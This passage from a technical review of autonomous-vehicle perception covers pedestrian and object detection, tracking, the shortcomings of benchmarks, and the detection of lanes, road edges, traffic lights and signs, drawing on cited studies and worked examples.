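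## Detecting pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles

Current detectors find most cars and adults close to the vehicle but do much worse with distant bicycles, children, and people who are mostly hidden. A single average score does not show this difference.

### From hand-designed features to transformers

In the 2000s, a typical pedestrian detector slid a window across the image and measured the strength and direction of the edges inside it. A classifier then tested whether the pattern resembled an upright person. These detectors often failed when background clutter or another object broke up the person's outline.

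Convolutional networks, which apply many layers of small learned filters to an image, replaced hand-designed features in the 2010s. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides detectors based on these networks into two types. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each one. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, locate and classify objects in a single pass, which is faster but usually less accurate.

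Transformers followed from about 2020. A transformer combines information from all parts of its input and learns how much weight to give each part. Many transformer detectors start with a fixed number of "object queries", slots that each end up holding one object or nothing. *MambaFusion*, for example, refines 300 queries in six steps. A fixed number of slots can be a weakness in a crowded street. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023, since extended to detectors from 2026) compared a transformer limited to 300 queries with CenterPoint, a convolutional detector that has almost no limit. The transformer found 91.2% of pedestrians using cameras and lidar, while CenterPoint found 95.5% using only lidar.

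### How a 3D detector produces a box

Detectors that find objects by their centers, such as CenterPoint, became the dominant type on the nuScenes dataset, according to Deniz and Koçyiğit. Such a detector takes the latest lidar sweeps, shifts the older ones to cancel the car's own motion, and stacks them all. Ma and colleagues stack ten sweeps, which cover about half a second on nuScenes. The detector sorts the points into small cubes, 30 centimeters wide in *MambaFusion*, and a convolutional network computes features for the cubes that contain points. The detector then flattens these features into a bird's-eye-view grid, which can also hold camera features.

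The network uses this grid to produce one heat map per class, in which each cell holds a score for how likely an object of that class is to be centered there. The pedestrian at the curb should appear as a peak on the pedestrian map, 21 meters ahead and 2 meters to the side. For each peak, the network also outputs the object's exact position, length, width, height, orientation and velocity.

The network learns to estimate velocity from the smear of points that a moving object leaves across the stacked sweeps. A person walking at 1.4 m/s, for example, moves about 0.6 meters over ten lidar sweeps. If the person started walking only a tenth of a second ago, nearly all the sweeps show someone standing still, so the estimate is likely to lag.

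Neighboring cells often produce several boxes for one object, so a final step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it. Many detectors do this across a group of similar classes. Ma and colleagues point out that this tends to delete the boxes of rare objects, because common objects get higher scores. For example, the detector could keep an adult's box and delete that of a child standing close by. Ma and colleagues' version deletes a box only when it overlaps a higher-scoring box of the same class.

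### Tracking

A tracker links the boxes from successive frames. It keeps a list of known objects, each with a position and a velocity, and predicts where each should be in the new frame, usually assuming that it keeps moving as before. It matches each prediction with the nearest or most overlapping new box and uses that box to correct the object's position and velocity. The tracker may add an unmatched box to the list as a new object. When a known object has no matching box, the tracker keeps predicting its position for a while, then deletes it if it still has no match.

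When an object blocks the sensors' view of a pedestrian, the tracker maintains the track by predicting the person's position. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van for one second, the tracker moves their estimated position forward by 1.4 meters. If the person has stopped behind the van, the estimate is wrong by 1.4 meters. Developers must choose how long to keep a track without a new detection. A short limit deletes the tracks of people who are still there, while a long one may cause the car to brake for people who have left.

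Some trackers also compare appearance so they can recognize someone who reappears in an unexpected place. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, tested one tracker that does this and two that don't, and found only small differences, but their camera was fixed to a pole four meters high. A camera on a moving car has a lower viewpoint, and other vehicles hide people from it more often.

Liu and colleagues scored the trackers with higher-order tracking accuracy (HOTA), which penalizes broken tracks as well as missed and false detections. For each correct detection c, it computes A(c), which measures how well the track containing c matches the real object's whole path:

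HOTA = √( sum of A(c) ÷ (correct + missed + false detections) )

Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in all 20 frames of a recording, but the tracker loses the person halfway through and starts a new track. The detector's recall is 100%, but each track covers only half of the person's path, so A(c) is 0.5 for every detection and HOTA is √(10 ÷ 20) = 0.71.

When a track breaks, the car loses the object's history. The new track starts without a speed estimate, and the tracker may need several frames to make one, which can delay braking. A change of class can have the same effect, because many trackers pair only boxes of the same class and start a new track if the label switches from bicycle to pedestrian. The predicted motion also changes, because cyclists and pedestrians move differently. The changing labels in the 2018 Uber crash therefore mattered even though the car had detected the pedestrian.

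### Results by distance, occlusion and darkness

On nuScenes, camera-only detectors now come fairly close to lidar detectors in accuracy. *CAM3DNet* (2026) reports 57.1% mAP on the test recordings for a camera-only detector. Ma and colleagues' version of CenterPoint, a lidar design from 2021, scores 64.8% on the same ten classes, though on different recordings. But this holds only at the short distances nuScenes covers, not at the highway distances in TruckDrive.

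Ma and colleagues retrained detectors on 18 nuScenes classes, including rare ones that the standard benchmark ignores or merges, and split the results at 30 meters. The table gives average precision for CCF, a camera-lidar transformer from 2026, and for their own system, which combines the final detections of a lidar detector and a camera detector.

| Class | CCF, under 30 m | CCF, over 30 m | Merged detections, under 30 m | Merged detections, over 30 m |
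|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 93.8 | 70.2 | 93.5 | 71.4 |
| Adult | 88.8 | 60.8 | 90.2 | 63.9 |
| Motorcycle | 81.4 | 43.1 | 85.3 | 49.2 |
| Bicycle | 72.2 | 19.7 | 81.3 | 26.5 |
| Child | 8.1 | 0.4 | 37.0 | 1.5 |

Among the common road users, detection scores drop most steeply for bicycles. With a half-second delay and firm braking, a car can stop within 30 meters from about 62 km/h. A detector that reliably finds bicycles only within 30 meters may therefore be adequate in a city but not on a fast rural road. The bicycle class includes parked bicycles, so these scores are only a rough guide to how well the detectors find cyclists.

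Camera-based detectors miss far more pedestrians when the pedestrians are partly hidden. CityPersons, a widely used benchmark of daytime street images, scores detectors by log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several permitted rates of false detection. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) lists results for detectors from 2018 to 2021. Their miss rates were about 6–7% for pedestrians at least 90% visible and 47–53% for those less than 65% visible.

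Recent detectors still miss many pedestrians, especially those who are largely hidden. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), a small network for limited hardware, found 52.9% of the pedestrians in CityPersons, and 79.7% of its detections were correct. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), the detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians in KITTI, an older driving dataset, compared with 3% of visible ones. The same paper proposes identifying partly hidden people by estimating each person's distance in two ways from one image. If the estimates disagree, something is probably covering part of the person. The method ranked a heavily hidden pedestrian as more likely to be hidden than a fully visible one 91% of the time, but it works only on people the detector has already found.

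Systems with lidar appear to lose less accuracy when objects are partly hidden. Ma and colleagues compared three such systems, which found 83–84% of objects that were at most 40% visible and about 96% of those at least 80% visible. This measure is more lenient than the CityPersons one because it includes vehicles and does not penalize false detections.

Darkness affects some detectors much more than others. Li and colleagues tested eight pretrained camera detectors on images from CityPersons and two other driving datasets, counting only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. Four general-purpose detectors missed 5–13% of adults by day and 7–19% at night. Four detectors designed for pedestrians missed 27–35% by day and 50–73% at night, probably in part because their developers had trained them on CityPersons, which has no night images.

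### What the scores leave out

Benchmark designers decide which objects count toward the score. The nuScenes benchmark drops every object that returned no lidar or radar signal, so failing to detect a person whom those sensors missed does not lower the score, even if the person was visible to the cameras. It also excludes police vehicles, and Deniz and Koçyiğit note that a correctly placed box on a police car counts as a false detection. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the Caltech pedestrian benchmark even includes a person walking in an enclosed corridor above the street.

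A detector can also raise its average precision by reporting many doubtful boxes. When Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered their confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of boxes rose from 143,012 to 277,291 and mAP rose by 3 points. The recordings contain only about 122,000 scored objects, so more than half of the boxes at the lower threshold must be wrong or duplicates, and a car that braked for every box would be undrivable.

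A car would ignore detections below a confidence threshold, which can greatly increase the share of pedestrians it misses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested YOLOv12-X, a large general-purpose detector from 2025, on European street images. The detector missed 5.5% of pedestrians when every detection counted, 19% at a confidence threshold of 0.25, and 51% at 0.75.

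Speed errors have little effect on the nuScenes detection score (NDS), the benchmark's combined measure. Half of this score is mAP, and the other half comes from five kinds of error in the matched boxes: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a vehicle is parked. Velocity accounts for a tenth of the total. A detector loses that whole tenth once its average velocity error reaches 1 m/s, so an average error of 5 m/s lowers the score no further.

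High-scoring detectors can also be slow. CCF took 632 milliseconds per frame on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost nine meters in that time. Ma and colleagues' merged system took 360 milliseconds when its two detectors ran in parallel. They also say that none of these systems has been tuned for use in a car, and that safety also depends on tracking, forecasting and planning, which detection scores do not measure.

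### Who gets missed more often

**Age.** The largest gap between groups of people is between children and adults. Li and colleagues had annotators label 19,524 adults and 591 children in their images. On average, the eight detectors they tested missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The table gives miss rates for a detector with one of the lowest error rates, a popular one-stage detector, and all eight detectors.

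| Detector | Adults, day | Children, day | Adults, night | Children, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5% | 25.6% | 6.8% | 33.8% |
| YOLOX | 10.8% | 40.8% | 17.8% | 54.9% |
| Average of eight | 18.8% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 63.2% |

The nighttime figures for children are based on only about 70 individuals. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they take up fewer pixels. This is plausible because the detectors tended to miss small bounding boxes in general, but the study does not compare children with adults who appear equally small.

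All eight detectors date from 2021 or earlier. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones still have trouble detecting children, since even their best system scores 32 for children and 89 for adults. But this score counts a child labeled as an adult as a miss, even though a car would still brake for an "adult". The wrong label could matter in other ways, because children may move less predictably. The finding that detectors miss children more often than they miss adults is well supported for older detectors, but nobody has yet tested it properly on the newest ones.

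There is only weak evidence for the much-cited claim that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often. The claim goes back to *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), which tested eight detectors on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. When a detector's box had to overlap the true one by 75%, average precision was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At the usual 50% overlap, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4, so the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less exact boxes around darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues warn that their sample is too small, and calculate that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians.

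Li and colleagues used a larger sample of 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, with the 50% overlap rule. The average miss rates differed by 0.44 points, which was not significant, and three of the general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that YOLO11, a 2024 detector, also found darker-skinned people slightly more reliably, but in general photographs rather than street scenes. Detectors may still place boxes less exactly around darker-skinned people, but no study has tested this on a large enough sample.

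In the night images from the 2019 study, the detector scored higher on darker-skinned people, of whom there were only 15. Later papers sometimes misreport this result. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, for example, cite the study for lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light.

Li and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how often the detectors missed women and men. At night, however, they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the gap was significant for six of the eight detectors.

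Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied how body position affects detection, using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the car and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. These gaps were about the same among pedestrians taller than 110 pixels.

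Both results are relevant to the pedestrian in the stopping example, who first stands at the curb and then crosses side-on to the car. In YOLOv12-X, the gap for standing people is larger, at 12.1 points, but the gap between side and front views almost disappears. The side-view gap may therefore be specific to certain models or training data. When the researchers trained the smaller YOLOv12-S further on pedestrian images, the gap for side views grew while the gap for standing people shrank.

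Hidden legs, as when a person steps out between parked cars, had a far greater effect. The detectors missed people 21 points more often when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12 points when a shoulder, elbow or wrist was hidden, and 5 points when an ear or part of the face was hidden. The study looked at one joint at a time, and someone whose ankles are hidden often has hidden knees too, so the legs alone may not account for the whole effect.

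There is little evidence on how well detectors recognize people who use wheelchairs or walkers. Liu and colleagues filmed graduate student volunteers acting as mobility aid users in a parking lot, and labeled about 28,000 images with nine categories, such as cane users and people pushing a wheelchair. They trained seven detectors on this footage, and the best reached 49.5% mAP. That score depends partly on telling the nine similar categories apart. It doesn't measure how often a detector trained on ordinary traffic would overlook a wheelchair user.

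The results for the nuScenes class of people on small vehicles, such as scooters and skateboards, are a more direct warning. Within 30 meters, CCF scored 6 and Ma and colleagues' merged system scored 49. Beyond 30 meters, both scored zero.

Reflective clothing helps drivers see pedestrians, but it can make them harder for a car's sensors to detect. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h toward a crossing mannequin in 167 night trials. When the mannequin wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down in any trial. The Honda did not slow for a fully reflective jacket either. The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in all but one of its 53 trials, so reflective clothing does not make detection impossible.

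Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may break up the human outline that the software expects. But they tested whole braking systems, so the cars may have detected something without meeting their conditions for braking. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which funded the study, extends the concern to road workers. Road workers' safety vests have reflective strips on fluorescent fabric, a combination the study did not test.

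### Objects outside the class list

A car also has to avoid objects that are rare or absent in its training data, such as a mattress or a fallen ladder. Adding classes helps only a little when examples are scarce. CCF averaged 9.2 on the six rarest of the 18 classes, compared with 79.8 on the five most common. Ma and colleagues' merged system averaged 29.2 on the rare classes but scored only 11.4 on debris.

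Their system projects each lidar box into the camera image and looks for a camera detection in the same place. If the two labels disagree, it keeps the lidar's box and the camera's label. When the researchers replaced the camera detections with the human labels, the average for rare classes rose to 73.6, so the lidar detector had usually located the rare objects but mislabeled them. For emergency braking, mislabeling an obstacle is much better than missing it.

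The system discards any camera detection that has no matching lidar box, on the assumption that it is probably false. In several examples of failure, it discarded heavily hidden cars that the camera detector had found.

Detectors that take text prompts, like the one Deniz and Koçyiğit used, can look for a new kind of object without retraining. But someone has to think of the object beforehand, and each extra prompt adds computing time. The wording of a prompt also affects what the detector finds. The prompt "person" also picked out people on billboards, so the researchers changed it to "pedestrian".

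Occupancy prediction can detect an object without identifying it. The network divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether something fills each one. A grid 80 meters on a side and 6.4 meters high, with cells 40 centimeters wide, contains 640,000 cells. Developers can produce much of the training data automatically by combining lidar points from a whole drive into a dense map of filled space. The planner treats filled cells as places the car must not enter, whether they contain a mattress, an overturned trailer or an animal that no one labeled. Some networks also estimate how each cell is moving.

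A filled cell carries less information than a labeled box because it doesn't distinguish a rock from a plastic bag, or a mailbox at the curb from a person about to cross. Low debris can be much smaller than a 40-centimeter cell, and finer cells require more computation, since halving their width multiplies their number by eight. The network also learns from examples of filled space, so it can still miss an object whose shape or surface is unlike anything in its training data. Occupancy is therefore most useful alongside a detector, which supplies the class and velocity needed to predict what a person or vehicle will do.

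## Detecting lanes, road edges, traffic lights and signs

An autonomous car needs to identify its lane, the edges of the road, and the lights and signs that apply to it. Without this information, it could drift into oncoming traffic or run a red light even if it detected every pedestrian and vehicle around it. Cameras provide most of this information, because it is largely in paint, color and symbols. Lidar helps detect curbs, and many systems also use a stored map.

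### Lane lines

Bounding boxes suit cars and pedestrians but not lane lines, which are long, thin and often broken. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternatives, most of which use segmentation, fitted curves or anchors.

In segmentation, the network labels every pixel as lane line or background, and a second step then groups the lane pixels into separate lines. This method can follow a line of any shape, but passing trucks and worn paint leave gaps in the detected lines, and the lines run together near the horizon.

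Curve-fitting networks output a few numbers for each lane line. With a cubic curve, x = ay³ + by² + cy + d, the four numbers a, b, c and d determine the line's horizontal position x at every height y in the image. The curve continues through parts of the line hidden behind a truck, but a small error in one number can move the far end of the line a long way.

Anchor-based networks start from a fixed set of candidate lines, typically straight ones at many positions and angles. For each candidate, the network estimates how likely it is that a real line runs nearby, and how far to shift the candidate sideways at each row of the image. This method is fast and works fairly well when part of a line is hidden. Tight curves are harder to detect because they resemble none of the candidates.

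After detecting a lane line in an image, the software must convert its position from pixels to meters on the road. Software that assumes the ground is flat misplaces the lane on hills, so newer networks estimate the line's position in three dimensions.

CULane is the best-known lane benchmark. It contains 133,235 images from more than 55 hours of driving by six vehicles, according to *GFSR* (2026). Detectors receive an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R). According to *HG-Lane* (2026), the scorer widens the predicted and true lines to 30 pixels and accepts a match if their intersection over union exceeds 0.5, or 0.75 in a strict version. If the lines are parallel, the prediction can be off sideways by up to 10 pixels at the 0.5 threshold and about 4 pixels at 0.75. For a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 61-degree field of view, 10 pixels cover 6 centimeters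 at a distance of 10 meters and 61 centimeters at 100 meters.

*DiffusionLane* (2025) reports an F1 score of 81.3% for its best version. Another version scores 81.2% overall, but 76.8% at night and 74.8% in dazzling light. The strict rule lowers scores much more than darkness does. In *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026), one anchor-based detector's score falls from 79.1% to 60.9% under the strict rule, and another's falls from 76.8% to 54.6%. These detectors often find the line but place it several pixels off.

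There is less evidence on how weather and worn markings affect lane detection. None of the nine CULane test conditions listed in *SAMIRO* (2025) is rain, snow, fog or worn paint. The closest to worn paint is "no line". *HG-Lane* fills part of this gap with 5,000 generated images each of snow, rain, fog, night and dusk, though generated images may leave out effects such as spray on the lens. On a different benchmark, *PoseDriver* (2026) scores 63.6% overall, 61.0% at night and 58.3% in extreme weather, even though a detection counts as a match with an overlap of only 0.3.

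Lidar could help detect lane markings in the dark, because it supplies its own light and paint reflects more of that light than asphalt does. *Cyclops* (2026) trained the same lane detector on camera images and on colorized images of lidar reflections. The lidar version reached an F1 score of 95.4%, compared with 96.2% for the camera version, but the test set had only 200 images.

### Road edges and drivable space

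When snow covers the lane markings, the edge of the road may be the only guide left. A curb is mainly a step in height, which lidar measures directly but which has to be inferred from camera images. A typical lidar method finds places where the points suddenly rise and joins them into a line. It fails to detect the curb behind parked cars and at long range.

Drivable-area segmentation labels each pixel, or each cell of a bird's-eye-view grid, as space the car can or cannot drive into. Zhao and colleagues stress that this differs from finding road surface. A work zone is paved, for example, but the car must stay out of it.

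Labels in the camera image also get coarser with distance. For the camera described above, mounted 1.5 meters over a flat road, one row of pixels covers about 1 meter of road 50 meters away and about 4 meters of road 100 meters away. A bird's-eye-view grid suits the planner better because its cells are all the same size, but errors in the camera's depth estimates carry over into the grid.

Benchmarks for curbs and road boundaries are less mature than those for lanes and signs. Zhao and colleagues also list whether a predicted drivable area is useful for safe planning as an unsolved question. If the network labels a narrow strip of sidewalk as road, the error could send the car toward people, but a score that counts correctly labeled pixels would hardly change.

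### Lane connections and maps built while driving

Lane markings often stop at an intersection, so even a perfect line detector doesn't show which exit a turning lane leads to. Lane topology describes which lane leads into which, and which light or sign applies to each lane.

To build a map while the car is driving, a neural network combines the images from all the cameras into a bird's-eye-view grid. It then outputs lane centerlines, road boundaries and crosswalks as chains of points with coordinates in meters. Another part of the network estimates the probability that each lane leads into each of the others, which requires 2,450 estimates for a scene with 50 lanes.

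The standard benchmark, OpenLane-V2, has 2,000 scenes. *TopoCurve* (2026) gives its overall score:

score = ¼ × (lanes + lights and signs + √lane connections + √lane–signal links)

The square roots flatter weak results. A score of 0.33 for lane connections counts as 0.57.

In *Is Endpoint Matching All You Need for Lane Topology Reasoning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a more serious flaw in OpenLane-V2. Its labels include invisible centerlines across each intersection, so connected lanes always touch. The researchers wrote a rule that connects two lanes if one ends within 3 meters of where the other starts. At intersections, this rule achieved 93–96% of the best score possible with the same detected lanes, about the same as trained networks.

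They then removed the invisible centerlines and asked for direct connections from each entry lane to its exits. The simple rule now found less than half a percent of the connections. The table shows how several trained systems, including the researchers' own TopoReach, did on this harder version.

| System | Lanes | Lights and signs | Lane connections | Lane–signal links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoReach | 33.7 | 53.6 | 32.7 | 37.3 |
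| CoPo | 31.9 | 47.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
| TopoPoint | 29.9 | 53.3 | 24.1 | 30.8 |
| TopoLogic | 31.1 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 25.5 |

The low scores for connections come partly from poor lane detection, because a connection counts only if the system has placed both lanes accurately. When Kim and colleagues supplied the true lanes, TopoReach's average precision for connections across intersections was 89.5. Even with the true lanes, 22% of the connections it reported were wrong when it found 90% of the real ones. A car that relied on a wrong connection could turn into a lane it must not enter.

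### Stored maps and live perception

A high-definition map stores the lanes, curbs, connections and signal positions of each street, usually to within centimeters. With such a map, a car can follow a lane that a truck hides from its cameras, and it doesn't have to infer how lanes connect through an intersection. But someone has to survey every street first and keep the map current. The car must also locate itself precisely, because a half-meter error shifts every mapped lane by the same distance. Live perception detects the road as it is now, but the car has to infer whatever its sensors can't see.

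A car that compares the lane lines it detects with those on its map can notice when the road has changed or its position estimate is wrong. For example, if a road crew moves a lane two meters to the left overnight, a car that relies only on its map will keep to the old lane and head for the barriers unless its obstacle detection intervenes. A car without a map may follow the old paint if it is still visible. If a car uses both and the detected lines stay two meters away from the mapped ones, it can slow down, rely on live perception, or stop and call for help.

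Zhao and colleagues describe a shift from fixed maps toward maps that vehicles update as they drive. Neither CULane nor OpenLane-V2 includes an outdated map, so these datasets can't show how well a car handles one.

*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a planner's performance with human-labeled lane connections and signal links, with a network's live predictions of them, and with neither. On recorded nuScenes drives, the planned path was off by an average of 0.62 meters and had a collision rate of 0.16% with either the labels or the predictions, compared with 0.72 meters and 0.22% without them.

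TopoMLP, the network that made the predictions, scores only 18.5 for lane connections on the nuScenes half of Kim and colleagues' harder test. If its predictions work as well as perfect labels, the recorded drives probably don't depend much on getting the connections right, which would make this result weaker evidence for driving without a map than it seems.

### Finding a traffic light and reading its color

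Traffic lights are small, and several are usually in view. DriveU, a large German dataset, averages 7.13 labeled lights per image, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*. One image has 45, many of them too small or unclear for people to read.

The first step in reading traffic lights is to find them with an object detector. Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025), in *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*, built a dataset of 33,044 images because existing public datasets lacked rain, some arrow types and wide-angle views. They included 2,776 images of medium to heavy rain because their earlier models had degraded severely in rain. A recent detector trained only on DriveU, an existing dataset, scored 53% mean average precision on the new test images. Training it on both datasets raised the score to 72%. The score also depends on correctly identifying each light's color and arrow,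 which appear in 25 combinations in the new dataset.

Once the system has outlined a light, telling red from green is easy. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) classified 11,318 outlined lights using fixed thresholds for hue and brightness, with no neural network. The red-green confusion rate was 0.40% to 1.34%. Most errors involved yellow.

Systems read a traffic light's color over several frames because any single frame can be wrong. If each reading is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is wrong only 0.9% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, since a branch or low sun can spoil all five frames. The vote also takes three frames to register a change from green to red. At 15 frames a second, a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 meters in those 0.2 seconds.

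*aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model rather than a simple vote. The model combines each new reading with how likely the light is to change from one state to another. This helps with brief obstructions and with flashing lights, which look switched off in some frames.

*Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that processes several video frames at once. On recordings from Chinese cities, it scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 79.6% with three frames and 85.8% with five, compared with 76.3% for the best single-frame method tested. On the DriveU dataset the gain was much smaller, from 70.3% for the single-frame method to 72.7% with five frames. The network did better than single-frame methods on partly hidden lights, and it stayed accurate at distances of up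 to 100 meters. But going from three frames to five cut its speed on an inexpensive vehicle chip from 25 frames a second to 13.

### How early the car must read a red light

A car that approaches a red light at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs 16.7² ÷ (2 × 2) = 69 meters to stop once the brakes take effect. Before that, it travels another 17 meters during a one-second delay, made up of half a second to confirm the color over several frames and the half-second basic delay from the stopping example. The car must therefore start identifying the light's color correctly 86 meters before the stop line.

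Near the center of an image, the width of an object in pixels is:

pixels = f × object width ÷ distance

Here f is half the image width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the field of view. The medium camera used by Polley and colleagues has 1,920 pixels across 61 degrees, so f is about 1,630. At 86 meters, a lamp 20 centimeters wide is then 3.8 pixels wide in the image and covers about 11 pixels. The table compares their three cameras. Its last column gives the approximate distance at which they began labeling lights, which was when a person could first recognize the color.

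| Camera | Field of view | Lamp width at 86 m | Pixels filled | Labeling starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 106° | 2.3 pixels | 4 | 50 m |
| Medium | 61° | 3.8 pixels | 11 | 130 m |
| Telephoto | 31° | 8.0 pixels | 51 | 200 m |

A car with only the wide camera would recognize the light too late for a gentle stop. If it recognized the light at 50 meters, it would have to brake at 4.2 m/s², and at 30 meters it would have to brake at more than 10 m/s², which most cars can't do even on a dry road. If the light hangs on the far side of the intersection, 25 meters past the stop line, the lamp is only 2.9 pixels in the medium camera. Shrinking images to save computing leaves even fewer pixels. TopoReach halves its images for lane detection but keeps the front image at full size to find lights and signs.

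The wide camera is still necessary close to the intersection. At 10 meters, the medium camera's view reaches only about 3.5 meters above the camera, so an overhead light can be out of frame. Polley and colleagues therefore run the medium camera all the time and switch a second video stream from telephoto to wide at that distance.

*Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (2025) describes the "dilemma zone", in which an automated car facing a yellow light must decide whether to stop or continue. In its example, with a three-second yellow, the car can reach the stop line before red only if it is within 50 meters when the light turns yellow. It can stop gently only from 86 meters or more, so between those distances it has to brake harder. Yellow is also the color that the simple classifier in *AnchorReasoning* most often got wrong.

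### Which light governs the car's lane

A car waiting to turn left may face a red left arrow and two round green lights. A system that reads all three colors correctly can still send the car into oncoming traffic if it applies a green light to the left turn. Whether the car may go also depends on its lane and intended turn, the arrow symbols, and which lights belong to neighboring lanes or the next intersection.

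One shortcut for deciding which traffic light applies to the car is to choose the largest and highest one in the image. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) notes that this often fails at complex intersections. Polley and colleagues found the same in their tests, for example when the shortcut chose an overhead light over a closer one for the car's lane.

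A more common solution is a stored map that lists the position of each light and the movement it controls. The system calculates where the relevant light should appear in the image and checks for a detection there. Polley and colleagues also group lights that always show the same color, so a clear view of one can correct a wrong reading of another.

This method depends on the map and on the car's estimate of its own position. Polley and colleagues describe an earlier system that accepts only detections within 1.5 meters of a mapped light. If the car misjudges its heading by one degree, the expected position of a light 100 meters away shifts by 1.7 meters, and the system discards a correct detection. It also discards correct detections if a road crew has moved the light.

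*One Perception, All Maneuvers* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system can tell from a single front image if the lights allow the car to go straight, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn. It tested this separately from color recognition. The false-go rate is the share of forbidden movements that the system reports as allowed, and the false-stop rate is the share of allowed movements that it reports as forbidden.

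| System | All four movements correct | False go | False stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' network | 80.3% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| General image network (Swin-Tiny) | 80.2% | 18.3% | 3.9% |
| Arrow matching (TLD-READY) | 75.2% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| Predicted lane–signal links (TopoPoint) | 54.4% | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| Untrained language model (Nemotron 3 Nano Omni) | 0% | 1.3% | 48.8% |

The best trained network allowed about one in seven forbidden movements, roughly ten times the highest rate of red–green confusion in *AnchorReasoning*. This large gap suggests that recognizing color is the easier part of the task, although the two figures come from different data and false-go errors also include lights that the network failed to find.

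The false-go rate includes movements the car wasn't going to make and is based on single images without a map, so it doesn't mean that a car would run one red light in seven. The labels are also questionable. When annotators could not reliably link a light to a movement, they marked the movement as having no light, which the benchmark counts as permission to go. An older map-based system described by Polley and colleagues treats a light it can't read as yellow, which is much safer.

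A driving model can misread a traffic light even at close range. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tested models that describe the scene in words before acting. One of them, ORION, named the color of red lights correctly every time at long range but only 54% of the time close up. A newer model, Alpamayo v1.5, was right 83–87% of the time on approach. Low resolution can't explain ORION's errors, since the lamp fills more of the image as the car gets closer. US regulators have also investigated Teslas that ran red lights, though a car can run a red light even when its perception is correct.

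Training data is part of the difficulty. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists relevance and lane association among the labels a driving dataset should specify, but Zhao and colleagues find that most traffic-light datasets don't link lights to lanes. In *Color Is Not Enough*, Trinci, Magistri and colleagues (2026) released 3,000 US images labeled with the relevant lights. They report that a network does better when it is trained to do two tasks together, picking out those lights and deciding whether the car should stop.

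### Signs, cones and people directing traffic

A car must also decide whether a sign it has read applies to it. A car on a highway may correctly read a 40 km/h limit that applies only to the exit ramp, and braking for it could cause a rear-end collision. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that detects signs up to 200 meters away, then discards those that are more than 100 meters ahead, face the other way or are too far from the car's road. A classifier then predicts whether each remaining sign applies to the car's path, since a speed limit may cover only one lane.

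Signs vary between countries, and many types are rare in training data. Zhao and colleagues note that most sign benchmarks treat each sign as an isolated object, so a high score is weak evidence that the car would obey the right one. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) found that many small models that combine vision and language read signs about as well as people, and some stayed accurate up to 30 meters, a distance a car covers in less than two seconds at 60 km/h.

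Temporary and electronic signs are harder because the car has to read their current message live. A stored map can give an electronic speed sign's position, but not the number it is showing. The sign's LEDs may also flicker, so a short camera exposure catches only part of the text. Zhao and colleagues count electronic signs and lane-closure boards as road infrastructure when they change the traffic rules, but none of the eight tasks in their survey is devoted to them.

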